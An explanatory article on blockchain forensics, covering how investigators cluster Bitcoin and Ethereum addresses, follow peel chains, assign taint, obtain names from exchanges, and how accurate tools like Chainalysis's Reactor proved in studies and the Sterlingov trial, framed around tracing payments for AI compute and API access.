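# Tracing payments for AI compute and API access: what blockchain forensics can and cannot reveal about misuse

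## What is a public ledger, and what counts as misuse of AI?

Blockchain forensics means following cryptocurrency from holder to holder, through a record of transfers that anyone can read, until it reaches a business that has the customer's name on file. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) lists market research, competitor analysis, compliance and law enforcement among the reasons people analyse these records.

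Companies that develop or host artificial intelligence (AI) sell time on powerful chips and access to finished models, and some buyers use these in ways that the law or the seller forbids. Whether investigators could trace those buyers' payments depends largely on where the payments are recorded. Most customers pay for AI by card, bank transfer or invoice, and private companies keep those records. Some pay in cryptocurrency, but it is hard to say how many. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that the data needed to measure the overlap between AI and crypto barely exist.

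### The ledger

A public ledger, or blockchain, is a shared record of transfers that anyone can read and nobody can quietly alter. Many computers each keep a full copy. They group new transfers into blocks, and each block contains a short digital fingerprint (a hash) of the block before it. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) explains that even the smallest change to the data produces a completely different hash. Someone who edited an old transfer would therefore break the link to every later block, and the other copies would expose the edit. Some companies run private blockchains that only approved members can use, but forensic work mostly concerns open ones such as Bitcoin and Ethereum.

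Bitcoin makes past records hard to rewrite. A computer may add a block only after solving a puzzle by brute-force computation, so a forger would have to redo that work for the altered block and every block after it, then overtake the rest of the network. In *Bitcoin*, the pseudonymous paper that proposed the system, Satoshi Nakamoto (2008) calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has less than one chance in a thousand of reversing a payment once five more blocks follow it. Against an attacker with 30% of the power, the same assurance takes 24 blocks. Investigators can therefore read a transfer from years ago as easily as one from this morning, and the people involved cannot delete it.

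### Addresses and private keys

An address is the account identifier that appears on the ledger in place of a name. To create one, the owner's software picks a long secret number at random, called the private key. It then computes a public key from the private key, and the address from the public key. Nobody can feasibly run the calculation backwards. An Ethereum address has 42 characters, "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal digits, according to the network's guide *Ethereum accounts*.

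To make a payment, the owner signs it with the private key, and anyone can check the signature against the public key. The money exists as an entry on the ledger, not on a phone or laptop, and the key allows someone to move it. Reports of stolen cryptocurrency therefore almost always mean that thieves obtained private keys, as Yaga and colleagues point out, and the victim generally cannot undo the transfer.

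A valid signature proves that the payer had the key, but not who the payer is. Opening an ordinary Ethereum account is free and requires no application, and one person can create as many addresses as they like. This arrangement is usually called pseudonymous, because each address has a visible history but doesn't come with a name.

### Two ways of keeping accounts

Bitcoin's ledger records transactions rather than running balances. Each transaction spends the outputs of earlier transactions and creates new ones, much as a shopper hands over banknotes and receives change. Suppose Alice has received payments of 0.3 and 0.4 bitcoin and wants to pay Bob 0.5. Her software uses both sums as inputs, a total of 0.7, and creates two outputs: 0.5 to Bob's address and 0.1999 to an address of her own. The remaining 0.0001 is a fee for whoever adds the block. An outsider can see the amounts, the addresses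 and the approximate time, but the ledger doesn't label which output is the payment and which is the change.

Nakamoto advised users to take a new address for every transaction but conceded that some linking of addresses was unavoidable, because a transaction with several inputs suggests that one party controlled all of them. Analysts use these links to group addresses into clusters that they infer are each controlled by one party.

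Ethereum works more like a bank. Each account has a balance, and a payment lowers one balance and raises another. Glassnode's *UTXO vs. Account-Based Chains*, a data vendor's guide, draws the same comparison. (UTXO, for "unspent transaction output", is the technical name for Bitcoin's banknotes.) A simple payment is easier to read because there is no change to sort out, but money that enters a balance can no longer be told apart from the rest. If an account receives 10 ether from a thief and 10 from an employer and then pays out 5, the ledger doesn't show whose 5 they were, so an analyst has to adopt a convention for assigning them.

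Some Ethereum accounts belong to programs, called smart contracts, instead of people. These programs run when a transaction reaches them, and people can use them to issue other kinds of money on the same ledger.

### Stablecoins, exchanges and identity checks

The prices of bitcoin and ether swing too much for a seller who wants to charge a fixed amount. A stablecoin is a ledger token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and its issuer keeps reserves to back it. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the total value of dollar stablecoins at about $308 billion, up 30% since April 2025. The best known are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. The Federal Reserve (2026) summarised the issuers' own disclosures, which state that Circle holds a full dollar of Treasuries, bank deposits and similar assets for each coin,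 while Tether holds $1.04, of which only about $0.74 is in assets of that quality.

Stablecoins are the form of cryptocurrency best suited to buying AI services. Wu reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and sometimes pay for things on their own, mostly transact in stablecoins, particularly USDC, because the agents need predictable prices. The x402 protocol lets software pay for a single web request in stablecoins.

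Most people eventually convert their cryptocurrency to ordinary money through an exchange, a business that swaps it for dollars or euros. Exchanges were among the major hubs of the Bitcoin ledger in its early years, and they are where a pseudonymous record can most often be linked to a named customer. That link depends on the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a business verifies its customers' identities, as a bank does when it opens an account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has extended those standards to exchanges and similar firms, but FATF's *Virtual Assets* (2026) still reports gaps in how countries apply them. Tracing an address to an exchange with weak checks may therefore not reveal who controls it.

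### What buyers of AI pay for

Compute is computing power for training or running AI models. A customer can buy the hardware, with one large payment and little afterwards, or rent it, usually priced per hour on one chip, such as Nvidia's H100. In August 2026 the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) charged between $4.72 and $5.19 for an H100-hour, depending on the region, and about $12.36 for an hour on the newer B200, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Customers pay the reservation fee up front. In AWS's worked example, which uses prices from March 2025, a buyer pays $6,041 to reserve four machines of eight H100s each for 48 hours. At the August 2026 rate, the same reservation in the same region would cost $7,973.

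Prices elsewhere are lower and vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for completed rentals from smaller AI-focused clouds in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. Rates for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the typical prepayment on longer terms at 25%. The spread in prices matters when estimating compute from a bill, since $1 million buys about 193,000 H100-hours at AWS's higher price and 365,000 at $2.74.

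Lawyers negotiate the largest deals over months between named companies, so nobody needs a blockchain to identify the parties. Wu lists a $9.7 billion contract under which IREN, a former Bitcoin mining specialist, supplies computing to Microsoft.

API (application programming interface) access is paid access to a model through software requests. The customer's program sends a question to the developer's servers with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. As with a private key, anyone who has a copy can spend the owner's money, but the developer issues the API key and can cancel it.

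Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often part of a word and is unrelated to the tokens on a ledger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale, lists $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million the model writes. A request with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out costs 3.6 cents. Charging a card for every such request would make little sense, so most customers buy credit in advance and draw it down. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* sets the minimum purchase at $5. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* explains that some larger customers instead receive a monthly invoice through the payment company Stripe. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also takes bank transfers.

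When a customer prepays for AI use, their bank statement might show a single $50 payment to the developer, while the thousands of requests that payment covered appear only in the developer's own systems.

The developer also collects some identifying details. New API customers at Anthropic describe their organisation and intended use, then enter payment details. This usually gives the developer a name, but asking for a name is weaker than a KYC check, and a customer can complete the form using a front company or a stolen card.

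### Four kinds of misuse

"Misuse" covers conduct with very different financial traces, and a method that catches one sort may be useless against another. Four kinds need separate treatment:

- Access by a barred customer. A person or company obtains a service although sanctions law, or the seller's own limits on which countries it serves, excludes them. The offence lies in who the buyer is. What they do with the model may be quite harmless.
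- Stolen or resold access. Someone runs up charges on another person's API key or cloud account, or buys from a reseller that has no permission to sell. Authorised resale is ordinary business and does not count.
- Harmful use by an ordinary paying customer. The buyer is eligible, pays with their own card, and then seeks help with something dangerous. Anthropic names wide-reaching cyberattacks and bioweapons as the risks with Fable 5.2, and by default keeps data from its use for 30 days for safety monitoring. The sums can be tiny: $5 pays for 125,000 tokens of the model's writing.
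- Undeclared large-scale training. A developer trains a powerful model without telling an authority that is entitled to know. Where no such duty exists, secrecy alone is not misuse.

Undeclared training is the only kind of misuse that has to be expensive. At $2.74 an hour each, running 10,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $59 million, but the money doesn't have to go to a single supplier. Wu describes a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that more than 70 independent operators trained together in early 2026 over Bittensor, a network that rewards participants in its own cryptocurrency.

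A single case can fall under several headings. For example, a sanctioned company planning an attack might buy access from an unauthorised reseller that uses stolen keys. The headings are still worth separating because an investigator has to establish something different for each: who the buyer is, whose account paid, what the model did, or how much computing took place.

### Visible transfers, visible names

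In Nakamoto's account, a bank protects its customers' privacy by letting only the two parties and the bank itself see a transaction. Bitcoin has to publish every transaction in a public ledger, so it protects its users' privacy by leaving names off the keys. Nakamoto compares this to the tape of a stock exchange, which shows the time and size of each trade but not who traded.

AI billing records are private, like bank records. The seller usually has the customer's name, payment method and usage log, and the card company or bank has a record of the payment. No one else can see these records, including a rival developer who suspects that the same customer is abusing several services. On a public ledger, anyone can list every transfer an address has ever made, but they may never find out whose address it is.

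Neither the public ledger nor billing records are complete, even for those who can read them. A stablecoin transfer to a seller of compute shows an amount and two addresses, but not what ran on the chips. The name on a billing account may belong to someone whose card details a thief has bought. Investigators developed their methods to find the names missing from the ledger, where anyone can see the transfers. How much can those methods do about the misuse of AI, when most purchases already have a name on file but don't appear on a public ledger?

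## How do investigators follow cryptocurrency to a named person?

An investigation usually starts from one or more suspect addresses and ends at a cash-out point, a business that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, according to a study of the value of cryptocurrency evidence in court (Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2019). The investigator identifies the suspect's other addresses, follows the money that leaves them, recognises a business among the recipients and obtains the customer's name through a legal order. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can attempt every step except the last.

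### The starting address

Investigators normally get the first address from outside the ledger. A ransom note contains one, a hacked company can see where its coins went, and a detective who buys drugs online learns which address received the payment.

Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022), in *How to Peel a Million*, gathered addresses from 627 posts on a help forum for victims of ransomware, software that locks a computer until the owner pays. They found 410 different addresses, 213 of which had never been used, presumably because the victims hadn't paid. Among the 197 used addresses, 75 had no visible link to any other address and 102 belonged to small groups averaging 58 addresses. The remaining 20 belonged to groups averaging 2.9 million addresses, run by exchanges, wallet services, mixers (services that pool coins to hide their origin) or illegal marketplaces. An investigator whose starting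 address is at an exchange can skip most of the tracing and go straight to the exchange.

### Grouping addresses

Investigators find a suspect's other addresses mainly through the multi-input heuristic, which infers that addresses spent together in one transaction have the same owner, a link Nakamoto conceded. Bitcoin requires a valid signature for every input, so whoever assembled the transaction normally had all the private keys, which strangers have good reason not to share. Strangers can build a joint transaction in which each signs only their own part, and some privacy tools do this, but ordinary wallet software doesn't.

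If one transaction spends from addresses A and B, and another from B and C, investigators put all three in one cluster. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013), which much later work builds on, applied this rule to the whole ledger as of April 2013 and reduced about 12.1 million addresses to at most 6.6 million users.

The rule works well because many people ignore Nakamoto's advice about fresh addresses and combine coins unnecessarily. Harrigan and Fretter found that large services were especially careless. Over Bitcoin's first seven years, 1,955 clusters, each with at least a thousand addresses, together received 23% of all transaction outputs. Naming the owner of one of these clusters therefore identifies one side of many payments. In *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026)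 still call the rule the most prominent one for clustering, and they trained a neural network to flag groupings that look wrong.

A cluster shows who controls the addresses, but that party may not own the money in them. Meiklejohn and colleagues define the controller as the party expected to make payments from an address. An exchange controls the addresses where its customers deposit coins, so one cluster may hold a million people's money.

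The multi-input heuristic misses any address that its owner never spends from together with another. Change-address heuristics catch some of these by guessing which output of a transaction is the payer's change. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' version, an output counts as change if its address has never appeared before and every other output's address has. They excluded transactions that create new bitcoins and those that send change back to an address they spend from. The rule worked because wallet software of the time created a new address for change and didn't use it again. Bitcoin doesn't require this, so analysts have to revise the rule when the software changes. A wrong guess can merge the clusters of two unrelated parties.

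*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) tested 26 rules for identifying which output of a transaction is the change returned to the payer. Some rely on amounts. A round sum is probably the payment, and an output smaller than every input is probably the change, because a payment that small wouldn't have needed all those inputs. Others compare technical settings. If the payer's software uses an unusual option and only one output is later spent with the same option, that output is probably the change. Most of the rules identified the change in only 10% to 30% of transactions, so analysts combine several.

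### An example with three transactions

Suppose a ransomware victim reports having paid 2 bitcoin to address A. The ledger then shows these transactions, each with a fee of 0.0001:

| Transaction | Spent from | Paid to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (2) and B (1) | C (0.4999) and D (2.5) |
| 2 | A (1) and C (0.4999) | E (1.2) and F (0.2998) |
| 3 | F (0.2998) | G (0.25) and H (0.0497) |

The first transaction puts A and B in one cluster. C and D are both new addresses, so the rule from Meiklejohn and colleagues cannot identify which one received the change. The amounts suggest it was C, since someone who wanted to pay 0.4999 could have paid it from B alone.

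A second victim pays 1 bitcoin into A, and the extortionist spends it together with the money at C. The multi-input heuristic adds C to the cluster, which confirms that C was the change address and that 2.5 bitcoin went to D. Möser and Narayanan used later spending like this to collect 35 million transactions with known change, so that they could test the other rules on them. In the second transaction, E has appeared on the ledger before and F hasn't, so F is probably the change address and joins A, B and C in the cluster.

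In the third transaction, F pays 0.25 bitcoin to G. Some hours later an exchange collects the money at G together with hundreds of other deposits, which places G in a cluster that analysts have already labelled with the exchange's name. The investigator can now ask the exchange whose account received the 0.25 bitcoin at G.

D and E remain as further leads. Investigators cannot tell from the ledger whether they belong to accomplices, to innocent sellers or to the extortionist, who may have moved money to a second wallet.

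### Peel chains

In the example, H holds the remainder and can pay someone else next. When this pattern continues, it forms what analysts call a peel chain, in which a large sum moves through a series of transactions that each make a small payment and send the rest to a new change address. A chain can run for thousands of steps. Exchanges and mining pools (groups that share the reward for adding blocks) also pay their customers this way, so a peel chain isn't suspicious in itself. To follow one, the analyst identifies the change, moves to the transaction that spends it, and notes who received the other output.

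Meiklejohn and colleagues tried this on an address linked to Silk Road, an online drug market. The address had received 613,326 bitcoin during 2012, and its last withdrawal, of 158,336 bitcoin, was split into three sums that each began a peel chain. The researchers followed each chain for 100 steps and found that 54 of the 300 payments went to exchanges. Someone watching only the exchanges' total balances would have missed these payments because they were too small to change the totals noticeably.

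They also traced 3,171 bitcoin stolen from a gambling site called Betcoin. The thief waited eleven months, until the price rose, then combined the coins with others and began a chain of transactions. One payment reached the exchange Bitcoin-24 after 10 steps, and another reached Mt. Gox, then a leading exchange, 10 steps later. About 374 bitcoin went to known exchanges. This was less than an eighth of the amount stolen, but an investigator needs only one payment to an account linked to a named person.

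Kappos and colleagues improved on this by using patterns across a whole cluster. Large services generate payments with scripts, which tend to put the change in the same position and use the same technical settings every time. The method searches for a next step that fits these patterns and stops if it finds two candidates or none.

### Which coins are the stolen ones?

The Betcoin thief mixed stolen coins with others before spending them. As with a mixed Ethereum balance, analysts then need a convention for assigning the coins. Suppose 3 stolen coins arrive in a wallet, then 7 clean ones, and then 2 leave:

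| Rule | Stolen coins in the payment of 2 | Stolen coins among the 8 left |
|---|---|---|
| Poison: any contact taints everything | 2 | 8 |
| Haircut: taint in proportion | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| First in, first out | 2 | 1 |
| Last in, first out | 0 | 3 |

Möser, Böhme and Breuker named the first two rules in *Towards Risk Scoring of Bitcoin Transactions* (2014), while considering how a blacklist of criminal coins might work. Under the poison rule, the tainted total grows whenever someone mixes tainted coins with clean ones. In the table, 3 stolen coins become 10, and in the paper's example, a theft of 7 bitcoin leads to 20 being invalidated. The haircut rule keeps the total constant but spreads it over more coins with each mix.

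*Bitcoin Redux* (Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) argues for first in, first out, because English courts have used it for mixed bank accounts since Clayton's case in 1816. *Making Bitcoin Legal* makes the same legal argument with a mixture of three stolen coins and seven good ones. To see how much the choice of rule matters, Anderson and colleagues followed about 46,650 bitcoin stolen in 2012 from customers of the hosting company Linode. By 2016, the haircut rule had tainted 93% of all addresses, too many to help find a thief, while first in, first out had tainted 1.35%.

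The shorter list is more useful, but it depends on a legal convention, and a thief who knew which one the police used could time their deposits to take advantage of it. Taint also doesn't identify anyone, and a shopkeeper who sells the thief a laptop receives tainted coins too.

### Ethereum and similar ledgers

An ordinary Ethereum payment has one sender and no change, so the two main Bitcoin heuristics don't apply. This matters for AI purchases because stablecoins such as USDC circulate on account-based ledgers like Ethereum. *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020) observes that people on these ledgers typically keep using the same address, which gives investigators some help by building a longer history in one place.

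The best substitute for clustering by inputs relies on how exchanges accept deposits. An exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address and later forwards the money to its main wallet, so two accounts that send money to the same deposit address probably belong to the same customer. *Tutela* (2022), which describes a tool for checking one's own privacy on Ethereum, explains how to find unlabelled deposit addresses. The tool looks for an address that receives a sum and soon afterwards forwards almost the same amount to an exchange's known wallet. The analyst has to set limits on the delay and the difference between the amounts, and any mistake here creates false links.

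Other methods look for one person collecting free tokens through many accounts, or for an account that has authorised another to spend its tokens. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026), a study of traders on the account-based ledger Solana, warns that such a link is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. For example, two strangers who use the same payment service can look like partners.

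Some people also use one private key on several ledgers. Their public key becomes visible when they spend bitcoin, and an analyst can compute the matching Ethereum address from it. *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (2026) used this to extend Bitcoin clusters to other ledgers. The method grouped 497,289 Ethereum addresses into 62,681 clusters, and 305,019 addresses on Tron, another account-based ledger, into 19,242. It doesn't work for anyone who has never used Bitcoin or who keeps separate keys.

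### Where the labels come from

A cluster remains anonymous until someone links at least one of its addresses to a name. Meiklejohn and colleagues did this largely by making 344 transactions with exchanges, wallet services, gambling sites, mining pools and shops, and noting which addresses sent or received the money. This gave them 1,070 labelled addresses. Clustering then extended the labels to more than 1.8 million addresses.

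Tracing companies do the same on a larger scale. Anderson and colleagues report that they employ people to make small payments into and out of exchanges and criminal shops. The companies also ask businesses directly. Chainalysis, one of the largest, gave Kappos and colleagues test data on which addresses belonged together, and had usually confirmed this with the service concerned. Police who seize a criminal service's server may find its list of addresses and its customers' orders, which can settle questions that clustering can't.

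Public posts are another source of address labels. Charities publish donation addresses, and forum users put addresses in their signatures. Meiklejohn and colleagues collected over 5,000 such labels, though they trusted these less than the labels they had established themselves. The website Etherscan publishes labels for Ethereum accounts, but most accounts have none.

An accurate label can also mislead. Fröwis and colleagues give the example of an address tagged "ransomware", which might belong to the attacker or to a victim. They want investigators to record who created each label and how, so that a court can judge it.

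### The cash-out point and the demand for a name

People usually cash out cryptocurrency through an exchange. Meiklejohn and colleagues argued in 2013 that nobody could convert large amounts without one, because websites that arranged private sales had too little trade. This may be why a thief who stole 3,257 bitcoin from people's infected computers had left 2,857 of the coins untouched. Meiklejohn and colleagues were describing the market of that time, and criminals today have more ways to convert money.

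The public trail generally stops at the exchange. Once a deposit joins the exchange's pool, a withdrawal from the same wallet the next day may belong to a different customer, so an analyst who kept following the coins could end up following the wrong person's money. Customers of the same exchange can also pay each other without any transaction on the ledger. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, the exchange lowers Alice's balance and raises Bob's, and only the exchange's own records show that Alice paid Bob.

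The investigator therefore sends the exchange a subpoena or similar order that identifies the deposit by transaction, address, amount and time, and asks for the customer's details. An exchange that does proper KYC checks should have a copy of a passport or identity card and proof of address. It may also have login records and the number of the bank account that received the proceeds. If the exchange is abroad, the request may have to go through another government.

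The account holder may still be the wrong person. Criminals buy accounts from others, and some people receive stolen money without knowing it. *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (2025) describes clustering results as guidance to be combined with other evidence, not as proof on their own. With a name, police can begin ordinary work such as searching a home, examining a phone or checking bank statements.

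### Freezing the money

Investigators sometimes want to stop bitcoin from moving before they know who has it, and for that they need the help of whoever holds the keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a thief who took 923 bitcoin from the mining pool Ozcoin and moved them to a wallet at the online service Strongcoin. Strongcoin intercepted the coins during an attempted withdrawal and returned them. If the thief had kept the coins in a wallet of his own, no company could have intercepted them.

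Stablecoin issuers have much wider powers. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can each add addresses to a blocklist in their coin's smart contract. The contract then rejects any attempt to send the coin from a blocked address, even with the correct private key. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim. Because the issuer needs only an address, it can freeze funds long before anyone identifies a suspect. But it must do so before the suspect moves the money to a new address or exchanges it for another currency.

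### From a 2011 deposit to an arrest

In April 2021 US authorities arrested Roman Sterlingov and accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer, for almost ten years. Kappos and colleagues reconstructed part of the case from the affidavit of a special agent at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. One of the main pieces of evidence was a 2011 deposit into Bitcoin Fog, which the agent connected to a withdrawal from Mt. Gox, where Sterlingov had an account in his real name.

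Kappos and colleagues checked whether software could find the same connection. Clustering alone couldn't, because the addresses that received the coins from Mt. Gox and those that paid Bitcoin Fog fell into different clusters. Following the money forwards from Mt. Gox failed after one step. Both outputs went to new addresses, and the next transactions had identical settings, so the software couldn't identify the change output.

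They then worked backwards from the deposit and reached the Mt. Gox withdrawal after seven steps. This direction is riskier because every Bitcoin transaction in 2011 had the same technical settings, so the software could not detect whether the coins had passed to someone else and could have continued backwards indefinitely. The link was more convincing because three of the sums in the deposit led back to a single output of the withdrawal. The rest of that output was still unspent, so none of it had gone anywhere else.

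The ledger showed the route, the amounts and the dates. Analysts labeled one cluster of addresses as Mt. Gox and another as the mixer Bitcoin Fog. Sterlingov's name came from the Mt. Gox account. A customer of the mixer would have left the same trail, so prosecutors needed other evidence that he operated it. A jury convicted him in March 2024.

Mt. Gox had gone bankrupt in 2014, seven years before the arrest. If its customer records had been lost, the seven steps would have led to an exchange withdrawal with no name attached.

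## How reliable is blockchain tracing, and when does it fail?

The case against Sterlingov relied partly on commercial software that attributed more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog, far too many for anyone to check by hand. Such software can put the wrong name on an address or fail to name one that it should.

Suppose an online drug market has 400 addresses. Tracing software attributes 100 addresses to it, and 95 of those are correct. The software's precision, the share of its attributions that are right, is 95%. Its recall, or coverage, the share of the market's addresses that it found, is about 24%. Low precision can put innocent people under suspicion. With low recall, some payments to the market appear to go to unidentified addresses.

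Measuring either one requires a true list of the service's addresses, and normally only the service has that.

### Chainalysis and three seized services

Police sometimes obtain such a list by seizing a service's records. Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025), in *Ghost Clusters*, compared the attributions sold by Chainalysis, the market leader, with records from a mixer called BestMixer and two online drug markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They first interviewed front-line investigators about how they use tracing software, so that the tests would resemble police work. They then compared the lists of addresses, the money flowing through them and what the addresses were used for, because comparing the lists alone would give an address that received one small payment the same weight as one that handled thousands of withdrawals.

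Chainalysis's coverage ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, and fewer than 0.5% of results were false positives. Lubbertsen and colleagues therefore describe its attributions as a reliable lower bound. An investigator can be fairly confident that money traced to one of these services went there, but where coverage was lowest, the true total would be about four times the traced amount.

High coverage depended on attributing certain key addresses, and coverage changed over time. Two investigators who look up the same payment a year apart may therefore get different answers, so a court should know the date of the labels and the company that supplied them. Lubbertsen and colleagues also added data from a second tracing company and found it hard to generalise from one provider to another.

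Police and compliance staff often use these tools to clear people as well as to catch them, and coverage matters more than precision when clearing someone. If the software misses three quarters of a market's addresses, a customer with no visible link to the market may still have paid it. Thomson Reuters similarly concludes that official crime figures probably understate the amount of crime, because tracing companies report only what they can prove with more than 99% confidence. FBI data on losses are indeed higher.

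### The multi-input heuristic by itself

Anyone can run the multi-input heuristic on a copy of the ledger without buying a company's labels. In *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) tested it against lists of addresses that European exchanges and similar firms had to report by law. They used nine established metrics, and the results depended heavily on the metric.

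When tested only on the reported addresses, the heuristic never merged two of the reported services, and it grouped pairs of addresses from the same service with a recall of 0.71. This recall is close to an older result that Fröwis and colleagues cite in *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019), in which the heuristic alone linked 69.34% of addresses on average.

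But one large service accounted for most of that 0.71. Counting pairs gives large services more weight because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of addresses. A service with 1,000 addresses has 499,500 pairs, while 20 services with 50 addresses each have only 24,500 in total. A heuristic that grouped the large service perfectly and found no pairs in the other 20 would still score 0.95.

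The first test also left out every address that no service had reported. If a cluster contains 40 addresses from an exchange's list and 60 that are on no list, such a test checks only the 40 and finds no mistake. When Müller and colleagues assessed the full clusters, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44. The heuristic often found only some of a service's addresses or merged them into a larger cluster, and for some services it failed almost completely.

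The precision figure may be too low, because a test would count addresses the heuristic had grouped correctly as errors if the firm had left them out of its report. Such omissions are less likely to explain the near-complete failures.

### Why the two results differ

| | Lubbertsen and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Chainalysis's finished attributions | Multi-input heuristic alone |
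| True records | Three seized illegal services | Firms reporting under European law |
| Share found | 24.54% to 94.85% | 0.71 on reported addresses, 0.44 on full clusters |
| Errors | Under 0.5% false positives | Precision 0.36 on full clusters |

Chainalysis's Reactor software uses three methods to attribute addresses, according to Money Laundering News, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr. The first is the multi-input heuristic, which the company calls co-spending. The second uses patterns of behaviour particular to one service, and the third uses information from sources outside the ledger, such as leaked data, court documents and exchanges. While the multi-input heuristic alone merges every set of inputs, a company can decline to attribute an address when it is unsure. This avoids errors but lowers coverage.

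The precision of 0.36 is therefore not an error rate for Chainalysis, and the company's low rate of false positives is weak evidence that the heuristic would be accurate for an analyst who runs it with free software and no corrections. The services studied also differed, and a legal exchange may manage its addresses quite differently from a drug market.

The harm from a mistake depends on how investigators use the cluster. If a wrong cluster leads them to ask an exchange about an address it doesn't own, the exchange can tell them so, with little harm. But freezing the money at that address could deprive a stranger of their savings. Müller and colleagues want prosecutors and judges to consider the heuristic's uneven reliability at every stage, from first suspicion to seizure and trial. Fröwis and colleagues warn that wrong clusters can even lead to false convictions.

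### Did Chainalysis already know the answers?

Police had seized all three services before Lubbertsen and colleagues tested the software. MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), a reposted opinion piece, objects that Chainalysis had probably learned from these cases. Its writers, who had contributed to a court brief criticising the company's tools, compare the study to testing a statistical model on the data used to build it, which nearly always gives better results than testing it on new data.

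The results only partly support this objection. Chainalysis missed three quarters of the addresses at one of the services, which suggests that it had not copied the full seized list for that service into its database. The objection is stronger against the low rate of false positives. Engineers who had studied these services could have adjusted their rules until the errors disappeared, and the same rules might do worse on a service the engineers had never seen. Police had also managed to seize all three services, and those still running may be harder to trace. A fairer test would store a company's attributions before a seizure and compare them with the server's records afterwards.

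*Hazy Transparency* used another kind of test, running the multi-input heuristic on imaginary Bitcoin transactions in which many people pay at once. It built these transactions from deposits and withdrawals in ten pools of Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a program on Ethereum. In every pool, the false-positive rate was at least 7% and the false-negative rate was at least 18%. Both rates exceeded 50% in four pools.

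They admit that this was a "particularly brutal" test. The heuristic assumes that one party controls all the inputs, and they chose data for which they knew this was false. The test shows what happens when the assumption fails, but not how often it fails on the real ledger. Their stronger point is that an investigator may not know whether the assumption holds for an unfamiliar service.

### United States v. Sterlingov

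On 29 February 2024, twelve days before the jury convicted Sterlingov, the trial judge ruled that the prosecution's experts could rely on Reactor. US federal judges screen expert evidence for reliability under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The Supreme Court's Daubert decision gives them four questions to consider: whether the technique has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether it has a known error rate, and whether specialists generally accept it.

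The defence argued that Reactor had not been peer reviewed and had no known error rate. Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, a prosecution witness, had said that she knew of no published work showing Reactor's accuracy and that the company relied on customer feedback, according to Digital Money Box's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is ‘Unaware’ of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works*. TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows* reports that the judge refused to let the defence inspect the source code.

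Chainalysis replied that its clustering rule gives deterministic results, which others can verify and reproduce. This is a better response to the criticism that the method is secret than to the criticism that it makes errors, because a rule based on a false assumption will give the same wrong answer every time.

The prosecution had more direct evidence. Luke Scholl, an FBI specialist who had used Reactor since 2016, testified that subpoenaed exchange records regularly confirmed its attributions. Reactor also correctly attributed transactions that undercover agents had made with Bitcoin Fog, which Scholl confirmed by tracing them manually. A confidential cooperating defendant reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146% of them accurate. At that rate, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses attributed to Bitcoin Fog would be wrong.

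The subpoenas and the defendant's review began with addresses that Reactor had already attributed, so they could reveal false positives but not addresses it had missed. The undercover transactions could have exposed a missed address, but only one that the agents had dealt with. Bisbee testified that the software tends to leave addresses out because the company is cautious. Missing addresses usually matter less to a defendant than wrongly attributed ones, though they could hide another suspect.

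The judge accepted the evidence. Money Laundering News explains the reasoning on each of the four questions. Investigators could test Reactor by manual tracing and with a competitor's software, which had given similar but slightly different results. Reactor had not been peer reviewed, but academics had studied and widely approved the multi-input heuristic. No one had compiled an error rate, but the other methods had not turned up false positives. Government agencies and banks used the software widely. The judge added that Daubert is not a checklist and that the defence could challenge the evidence in cross-examination.

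Some of this reasoning looks weaker now. Wide use by customers doesn't show that Reactor is accurate, and academic support for the multi-input heuristic doesn't extend to Reactor's other two methods. The judge also didn't have the two recent accuracy studies. Lubbertsen and colleagues' results would have helped the prosecution on false positives, and the defence could have used Müller and colleagues' results to question the academic support for the multi-input heuristic.

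Still, the dispute over clustering had little bearing on whether Sterlingov had used Bitcoin Fog, because he had agreed in testimony before the trial that Reactor correctly linked his accounts to it. He denied running it, and on that question the prosecution also had forum posts, items found in his possession and records of internet connections.

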